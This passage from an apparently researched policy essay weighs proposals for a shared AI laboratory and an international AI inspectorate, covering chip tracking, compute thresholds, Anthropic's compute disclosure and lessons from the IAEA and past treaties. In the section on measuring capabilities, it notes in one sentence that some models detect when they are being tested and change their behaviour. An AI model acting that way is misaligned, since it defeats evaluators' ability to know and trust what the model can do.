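Companies would begin with small commitments. One might contribute 1% of its computing power, another might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Some commitments would take effect only once enough other companies had made them, so no company would have to take a large risk alone. Brundage hopes the project would eventually be far enough ahead of all its rivals to slow down when a safety problem appeared.

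A simple calculation shows how much time such a lead might buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have equal computing power and four of them merge. The merged laboratory can train a model with four times as much computation as the fifth company can. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of *k* each year, the fifth company can match that model after:

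t = log 4 / log k

Scher and colleagues estimated *k* at 3, which gives the laboratory about 15 months. If *k* were 6, it would have about nine. The fifth company would catch up sooner if it bought more chips or stole the laboratory's methods. But if the five companies stayed separate and governments built a sixth laboratory of the same size, nobody would have any extra time.

The main weakness of a shared laboratory as a safety measure is that, unless other developers stop or join, it is one more competitor, and its rivals may speed up in response. Brundage's plan avoids this problem only if the leading companies give up their independence, and he leaves open how they would make money from what they built together. He suggests that they might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation. That seems plausible after a serious accident, but less so while investors are rewarding each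 company for getting ahead.

To protect the lead, Brundage would divide the laboratory's technical secrets between teams, so that a single defector could not take all of them. This is very different from CERN, the institution he names, which publishes its results. He accepts that too much secrecy would make outsiders distrust the project, and he would make public who makes decisions and how, while keeping the weights secret. Researchers elsewhere could study the models through controlled access. This could work for testing a model's behaviour, but it is harder to reassure a government that suspects its rivals are learning things inside the laboratory that it can't learn from outside.

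Brundage wants the United States to lead the project and thinks China needs to be involved soon. At the time of writing, he was unsure what the Trump administration would do, and he noted that the president likes making deals. American officials have since rejected global governance of AI, so for now the plan lacks American support, which it needs most.

Asked whether the project would become a huge and useless bureaucracy, he answers, "It could be!" He also says the project might fail as the Baruch Plan did, although he sees two hopeful differences: private companies rather than armies developed modern AI, and a few firms control essential steps in making the chips. The second difference is specific to AI, but it helps an inspectorate at least as much as it helps a laboratory.

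### Reasons that depend on AI

The argument about training costs is the closest to the case for CERN. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* says that developing a frontier model costs 3.5 times more each year, and that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to develop one. Anyone can check this claim, and it would not be true of most software.

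If the claim is right, it also counts against a laboratory with a fixed budget. A model that cost €1 billion in 2027 would have a successor costing about €12 billion in 2029 and €43 billion in 2030. The blueprint's full budget would soon be too small. The think tank also cites DeepSeek, which built a strong model with relatively little money, as evidence that newcomers still have a chance. But if a small Chinese company can do that, France or Germany may not need to pool its money with other countries.

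Brundage's argument about racing also depends on the fact that nobody yet knows how to keep very capable AI under control. The public usually benefits when companies compete to develop a technology, but competition is more dangerous here because a company that pauses to work out how to control its AI may lose its place to one that does not. This is a good reason to merge the leading companies, but not to build a new laboratory in Europe while they carry on.

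Leaks are a particular danger with AI because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product, while someone who stole all of CERN's data would still have no collider. But adding countries and partners gives more people the chance to leak, which is an argument for a small laboratory, or for better security at the companies that already have the models.

Other reasons would support a joint European project on almost anything. The Centre for Future Generations hopes that the laboratory would show that Europe can overcome its old weaknesses in technology and would improve relations with Britain after Brexit, but a battery laboratory could do both. Supporters also draw on CERN's reputation. In its action plan of April 2025, quoted in AIwire (2025), the Commission said that the inspiration for a network of large data centres came from "the ambition that underlies CERN". Sharing that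 ambition does not settle who would run the data centres or what they would be for.

### Sovereignty on a larger scale

Most of the European case is about independence. The Centre for Future Generations warns that relying on American or Chinese suppliers could expose Europe to data theft, restrictions on service and bad terms of trade. Hoos and Irgens describe Europe as a "technological vassal" of a few American companies. Such arguments would be ordinary sovereigntism if they were made about France instead of Europe.

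Members would, however, have to give up some national control over funding. Other countries could outvote the German government on how to spend money it had contributed, and a French researcher might lose funding to a better project in Poland. A strict national sovereigntist would object. The plan is therefore internationalist in how members would treat each other, but mostly sovereigntist towards everyone else.

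If the United States and China offered Europe a fair share in a single global laboratory, a supporter's response would help show which of these matters more to them. An internationalist who mainly feared an AI race would probably be delighted. The Centre for Future Generations might well refuse, because it argues that the world needs several centres of innovation and would limit full membership to trusted allies. Its caution could still come from the nature of AI, since members would be sharing weights that are easy to copy.

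The motive for founding a shared laboratory does not determine how open it would eventually become. Hoos and Irgens note that CERN's founders also wanted to stop scientists leaving for America and to secure Europe's independence, but CERN now works with researchers from all over the world.

### What Europe has paid for

The European Commission has funded substantial computing power but, until recently, no central laboratory. AIwire reported that thirteen "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers, were under way by April 2025. The Commission also planned much larger "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) dates the call for bids to the end of July 2026.

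The Commission described these gigafactories, along with research grants called AI for Science, as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens reply that neither looks anything like CERN. They are right about the structure, since CERN has its own scientists, a treaty and a common research programme, while a gigafactory is where other people can train models. Its chips could still be useful to a laboratory set up by someone else.

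In February 2026 the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* also announced a prize competition for one project to train a large "sovereign" model. Portugal's science foundation, FCT, says the winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan for an open model in all 24 official EU languages.

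Germany runs a contest for new frontier laboratories. According to its innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), ten teams from five countries, including Britain and Switzerland, began work in July and can each win up to €26.5 million. The total budget is €125 million, so at most four teams could receive the full amount. This is nearly the opposite of CERN's approach, because the teams compete and each keeps its own company.

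The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the nearest thing to a shared laboratory. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced it on 2 December 2026 on behalf of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission. EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory, based on open science, for research that is too slow for private investors and too expensive for universities. It is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

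EFAI may have grown out of a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that nobody had decided who would pay for it, where it would be or who would lead it. If EFAI is the same project, it is starting about a year late.

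EFAI starts with a little over €1 billion. Most of this apparently comes from private partners, including the chip company AMD, which have promised €800 million over five years. Governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or roughly a ninth of one planned gigafactory.

Even if those hours are worth €2 each, which is only a guess, EFAI would have about €400 million a year in money and computing, while the Centre for Future Generations wanted at least €10 billion. With €400 million, EFAI could probably do valuable research and attract good scientists, but it is unlikely to match the largest American companies at training models. Its founders seem to know this, since they describe its work as going beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

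European leaders disagree about whether Europe should aim to match the Americans. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September that Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major change from 2025. In December Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was still convinced that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

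### Whether an agency should come first

A government with limited money and attention may have to choose between a laboratory and an agency. The case for starting with an agency is that the kind of laboratory governments are willing to build would do little for safety. A laboratory that did a lot for safety would require the leading companies to stop competing, and if they would not do that for an agency with legal powers, they are unlikely to merge. An agreement on what nobody may build could also begin without reorganizing the companies or spending €30 billion.

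The Future of Life Institute proposes both an agency and a shared laboratory, since a laboratory with a monopoly would need inspectors to find secret rivals. Under its plan, a country could import large numbers of AI chips only after agreeing to safe practices that inspectors could verify. The laboratory would train the frontier models and share them under the agency's supervision. If the laboratory opened before the inspectors were ready, no one could enforce its monopoly.

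A research centre does not depend on an agency in the same way, and an agency might depend on the research. Inspectors would need chips that reliably report how people use them, and the Centre for Future Generations includes such tamper-resistant hardware in its proposed laboratory's programme. Brundage's first step also includes developing location trackers and other security features. Governments could fund this work for far less than a laboratory that trains frontier models would cost, so the need for it is a better argument for a small research centre than for a large one.

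Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what is missing. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe has a reason to want more research. Someone who thinks companies already know enough to be more careful, and that governments won't make them, will want an agency with enforcement powers. This second view is less about AI than about how companies and governments behave, and it would be much the same for oil or tobacco.

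Governments can also agree on a laboratory more easily than on an agency, because a laboratory brings jobs, contracts and prestige to the countries that pay for it, while an agency mainly brings obligations. The seven governments that launched EFAI did not have to ask any company to stop what it was doing.

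## Technical evidence on what an AI inspectorate could check

A government that accepted limits on AI would want to know whether other countries were keeping to them. How much inspectors could find out depends mainly on the technology. On present evidence, they could do fairly well at counting and monitoring the chips that train frontier models, but they could not directly measure everything a model can do.

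### Material and ability

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. They count the centrifuges that enrich uranium, measure the proportions of uranium isotopes, and look for traces of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs). They can do this without being better at nuclear engineering than the people they inspect.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the IAEA and five arrangements for governing AI on six dimensions, such as legitimacy and accountability. The IAEA scores "strong" on accountability because its inspectors can measure what they are looking for, but the paper argues that AI capabilities "have no equivalent". If a model passes a test of whether it can carry out a cyberattack, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, inspectors learn much less, because it might have passed a different test. Some models can also detect when they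 are being tested and change their behaviour.

The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost offers the patterns in them only as hypotheses, but the point about tests doesn't depend on the ratings. That point is a strong objection to an agency that would certify models as harmless. It is a weaker objection to an agency that limits the computation used in training, because inspectors could check the amount of computation without knowing what the finished model can do. As Belfield argued, training depends on physical resources such as advanced chips and a large power supply.

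Advanced chips are like fissile material in that few organisations can make them and large amounts need large facilities. But chips leave no radioactive traces, and the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer a customer's question. Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

The comparison fails almost completely once a model exists. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so inspectors could not confirm that a country had deleted every copy. An inspectorate that counts chips therefore has to act before or during training.

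### Counting chips at the factory

New chips are the easiest thing for an inspectorate to check because few companies make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this tracking technically sufficient today, partly because governments could stop production at a handful of plants if it failed.

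No international agency keeps such a register yet, but outsiders can already estimate production. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s.

A register that started now would miss the chips already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for many large training runs. Some chips also cross borders illegally. Gomes cites an American case involving at least $160 million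 worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100.

AI computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%, Gomes reports. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of it. But the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so an agency that inspected only those companies would probably miss most of the chips.

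### Finding and entering data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s continuously draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. Satellites can photograph it without anyone's permission. In one small test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that searches satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but public evidence shows reliable detection only above about 10 megawatts.

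Satellite images and other public sources can also help outsiders estimate a facility's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity records can help if the utility cooperates, but they are less conclusive because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power.

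However, nobody can reliably tell from outside which models a data centre is training, so inspectors would have to go in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they jointly monitor everything entering and leaving the site, as American and Soviet inspectors agreed to do at missile plants under the START treaty. It rates this as highly feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside to make sure nobody adds, removes or alters chips.

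*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adopting another practice of IAEA inspectors, who check that a facility matches the design its owner declared. It also proposes inspections to look for undeclared sites, but warns that these will become harder to find as developers get better at spreading training over many smaller sites.

### Reading records of training runs

Records can show what chips were doing, which model they trained and how much computation the training took. If inspectors know how many chips a company has and how long they ran, the records should account for all of that time. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a plant's accounts with its stock of material. AI inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result.

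Researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs that would let a company show what it trained without revealing its data, and chips that securely report their own use. Koopmanschap and Barten say that these methods still need work on details and cost, and that nobody knows whether checks from outside the chip can cover older chips that lack built-in security. Until these methods are ready, inspectors would need regular physical access and would have to switch off any chips they could not check.

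Companies' accounts of their computing may be closer to practical use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job its chips do, including the user, model, data and purpose, and then publish how much of its computing goes into making AI more capable. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing at a company with a million chips, the equivalent of 60,000 chips could still be unaccounted for.

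METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what outsiders can now learn from a company's records. METR, which evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

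Anthropic had agreed to this assessment. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. An international inspectorate would have a harder job because some of its inspectors would come from rival countries. The company or its government might want to withhold the same information that inspectors needed to make their reports convincing.

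### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Most proposed agreements rely on a compute threshold, but developers keep learning to do more with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

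C = k × ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If this continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 6^t operations after *t* years. The last column of the table converts the operations into chips, using the earlier figure that sixteen H100s perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

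| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 16-week run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

Today this training run would need a data centre large enough for satellites to find reliably. A year later, one well below that size could be enough to reach the same capability. The training compute required would fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months and below 10^24 FLOP after about 31 months.

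The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Separate estimates from the Llama families were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. At threefold a year, the compute needed for the capability would take 25 months to fall below 10^25, while at fiftyfold it would take seven months. Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, dividing by six every year makes it look as if small clusters will be enough sooner than they will be.

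Smaller clusters are less of a problem if inspectors already know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks on registered chips and new production to keep working as thresholds fall, although at greater cost. Searching for undeclared sites, however, becomes impractical. An agency that registered nearly all the chips while most were still in large data centres would have less searching to do later.

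### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some took considerably less than 10^26. It also reports the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, which suggests that outside estimates are a poor substitute for a company's records.

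The disclosure shows that capability can rise a long way without crossing 10^26, though it does not prove that efficiency improves sixfold a year. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and that future models would be much bigger (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below that level. OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

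The disclosure's effect on proposed agreements depends on where they set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four agreements that specify a limit. Plans by Miotti and others and by Anthony Aguirre ban training above 10^27 operations and require a licence above 10^25. Developers could have trained most of the year's Claude models under either plan, though some would have needed a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets the ban at 10^25. This would probably have stopped some of these models, but Anthropic has not said how many were above that level. The disclosure has the least effect on the agreement by Scher and colleagues, because its limit of 10^24 is one hundredth of the figure Anthropic gave. But a lower limit makes inspectors responsible for much smaller sites.

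Several authors anticipated that their thresholds would need adjusting. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its thresholds without a full parliamentary vote. If the computation needed for a given level of performance fell sixfold a year, a panel that met annually would have to set the limit at a sixth of the level it considered dangerous to be safe until its next meeting. Scher and colleagues would combine adjustable limits with their proposed ban on research.

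*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives thresholds a smaller role, as a first filter regulators use to choose which models to test. This makes an error less harmful, but the filter still has gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a model can become more capable when it has more computing time to answer a question, and no limit on training captures that gain. Later training for a particular purpose typically adds less than 1% to the original computation.

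Limits could also apply more directly to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor AI. Pretraining loss would reflect better algorithms, but not the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Inspectors would also need access to the model itself, and would again face part of Rost's problem of measuring ability.

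An agency would also be under pressure to raise its threshold. As companies buy more computing power, more models cross any fixed threshold, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to raise it or deal with a large number of models. But efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. An agency with too few inspectors might still raise it to keep the work manageable.

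### Whether anyone has changed their mind

Under the revision test, advocates whose confidence rests on training runs being large and visible should have become less confident over the past year. Some have, mainly about how long inspections would keep working. Koopmanschap helped write the 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who argued that credible ways to enforce a pause already existed. They acknowledged that algorithms would improve but were fairly confident that an agency could keep up. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that finding undeclared chips would become intractable as thresholds fell, though they still consider control of chips promising.

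Barnett, who drafted the agreement with Scher and two others, has moved in a similar direction. In 2025 they assumed that efficiency would improve threefold each year. Barnett now cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that it is better to act sooner, while chips are still concentrated in a few places. That is reasonable if the chance of success is shrinking, but the argument would be hard to disprove if every setback counted as a reason to hurry. Barnett avoids this problem by saying that controlling chips would probably become infeasible if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

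*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long cooperation could last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and others have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. The figure depends on the example's assumptions, but such a deadline would be a problem for Belfield's proposal, in which inspectors enter data centres only at the last stage. Belfield said in 2024 that much better algorithms would weaken the case for an agency, so the evidence since then should also reduce confidence in that plan.

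IT之家 reports that Anthropic described a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish said the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. The lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. These are domestic rules, however, so Anthropic's support for a lower threshold doesn't show that it wants foreign inspectors.

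The disclosure is too recent for many people to have responded. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, but hoped to have misunderstood the implications. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

There is less evidence about opponents. The evidence on chips should make people who object that AI is intangible software somewhat more hopeful about limiting training, but not about controlling finished models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has opposed a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He said on 30 November that it was about one-hundredth of the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise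 Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later cast doubt on that hundredfold gap for at least one leading company. If Sacks objects mainly because he thinks the threshold is far behind the frontier, he should now object less. His concern about the cost to start-ups could remain just as strong, because that cost depends on what the rules would require.

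## The historical record of the IAEA, CERN and treaties in general

Even if inspectors could count every advanced chip, governments would still have to create an inspectorate and act on its reports. Engineers can't predict whether governments would do this, so people on both sides rely on what earlier institutions have done. The best-known examples are often less helpful than either side thinks.

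### What studies of treaties have found

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, and colleagues. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that over ten years the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the team ended up with 53 treaties.

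The studies measured things as different as trade and torture, so the team converted every result to a common scale:

z = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error measures the uncertainty in an estimate. A high *z* means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the effect may still be small, since a study with enough data can detect even a slight one. The review is therefore better evidence of whether treaties had an effect than of how much good they did.

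The table combines the main results with the counts of enforcement mechanisms in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect |

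Outside trade and finance, the team compared treaties with and without four features. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, made a detectable difference, but complaint procedures, transparency and oversight did not. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that future treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This seems to weaken the case for the milder proposals for an AI agency, which include little beyond inspection, a form of oversight.

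The finding about enforcement is weaker than it sounds, however, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement. Both were environmental, so the review can't show whether a security treaty with penalties would work. It also can't show much about inspectors, since oversight of a human rights treaty usually means a committee reading reports that governments have written about themselves.

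Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), was associated with less child labour and easier migration. But the agreement may not have caused these outcomes, because countries that join trade bodies differ from other countries in many ways. When researchers added WTO membership to existing studies of outcomes it should hardly affect, such as torture, they found a statistically significant relationship about 34% of the time, more than three times the rate expected by chance.

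Some treaties apparently did harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child afterwards had worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

Treaties also seemed to work better when few countries negotiated them (fewer than about five, according to Poirier), possibly because large meetings weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This supports starting an AI agreement with a few leading states, as Scher and colleagues propose, rather than with the whole UN.

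Sovereigntists who quote the title of Hoffman's review should also mention the trade treaties. The review's finding on enforcement, which internationalists may quote, rests on two treaties and should be presented with that caveat. The review covers 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, the ones that researchers happened to have measured well enough. It gives good reason to distrust broad promises without penalties, but not international agreements in general.

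Treaties can differ as much within one policy area as between areas. The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of success. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries acted in 1987 to reduce the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Developed countries had phased out the first group of these chemicals by 1995, and the rest of the world had done so by 2010.

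*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a problem as "benign" when states want the same thing and as more "malign" the further their interests diverge. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly, whereas countries upstream and downstream on a polluted river find it hard to compromise. AI could be either. Governments' interests are close if they mainly fear losing control of it, but conflict if they mainly want to get ahead of each other. In the second case, we can learn little from the success of the ozone treaty.

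### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. The offer began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which drew heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's ideas. The report proposed an international authority that would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work and controlled the world's uranium. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

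Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He wanted violators to face certain punishment that no country could veto. He introduced the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

The order of events was a serious problem for the Soviet Union, which would have had to accept intrusive inspections and stop its own programme first, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

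In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw the partly hopeful lesson that ideas which normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. By Hatz's account, they blame the Baruch Plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Some of those causes were avoidable. Less secrecy, for example, might have led to better decisions and more trust.

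Boudreaux and others put more weight on the balance of power. They argue that no rival could be expected to see a permanent American lead as fair. They contrast the plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

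These explanations lead to different advice. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, supporters of an AI agency should have a plan ready for the next shock and discuss it openly. If Boudreaux is right, a plan from the leading country will probably fail however well people prepare it, unless its rival has caught up or fears the technology as much as the leader does.

One case can't settle which is right, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. The comparison with the NPT doesn't settle it either, because the NPT required much less of the superpowers, which kept their weapons and restrained everyone else. Perhaps great powers find it easier to agree on limits for others than on limits for themselves. If so, a treaty that stopped American and Chinese companies from training models would be harder to agree on.

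The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt that rivals will hand a decisive technology to a common authority. It does not show how well such an authority would work, because governments never created the one it proposed. The pseudonymous blogger Signore Galilei (2026) concludes in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That seems a fair reading, since the weaker IAEA was established in 1957.

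### How the IAEA became stronger

The early IAEA inspected only the plants and materials that states had placed under its safeguards. From the early 1970s, NPT members without nuclear weapons had to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, but inspectors still concentrated on what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for additional agreements that gave inspectors more information and wider access, including to some undeclared places.

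Belfield, who proposes an AI agency that would also grow in stages, finds this history encouraging. It shows that an agency can learn from a failure, but the Board took six years to respond to the discovery in Iraq, and Iraq had not finished a bomb. An AI agency could rely on the same process only if its early failures were small enough to survive and the technology didn't change too much before the agency responded.

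### Iran and Syria

Iran is the IAEA's most important recent case. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how Iranian whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme. The IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. The sanctions led to negotiations and then to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which took effect in 2016. Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the limits and restricted the inspectors.

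In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

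The IAEA can also no longer establish the size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

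Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media, quotes Iran's ambassador as arguing that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. He has a point about the timing, because the bombing did interrupt the inspections. But Grossi says that inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle remains, so the attack doesn't fully explain why they haven't returned.

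Both sides of the argument about AI can cite the Iran nuclear deal. Internationalists can blame the United States for leaving an agreement that gave inspectors good access, while sovereigntists can answer that an agreement one election can undo never offered much protection. The case suggests that inspectors can supply good information while they have access, but governments decide whether that access lasts and what to do with the information.

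In Iran, the response also made later detection harder, which complicates the earlier formula for an agency's success, where the response is the last step. Scher and colleagues would let members of their proposed AI agreement disrupt a violator's project as a last resort, and those members could likewise lose track of the surviving chips.

The IAEA did worse in Syria. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency had not known about. Syria allowed one visit, in 2008, during which inspectors found traces of uranium, and then refused to let them return. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its Board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action because Russia and China were opposed. A sovereigntist could fairly use this case against an AI inspectorate, which would also have trouble finding small undeclared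 sites.

### What Brundage and Wasil conclude

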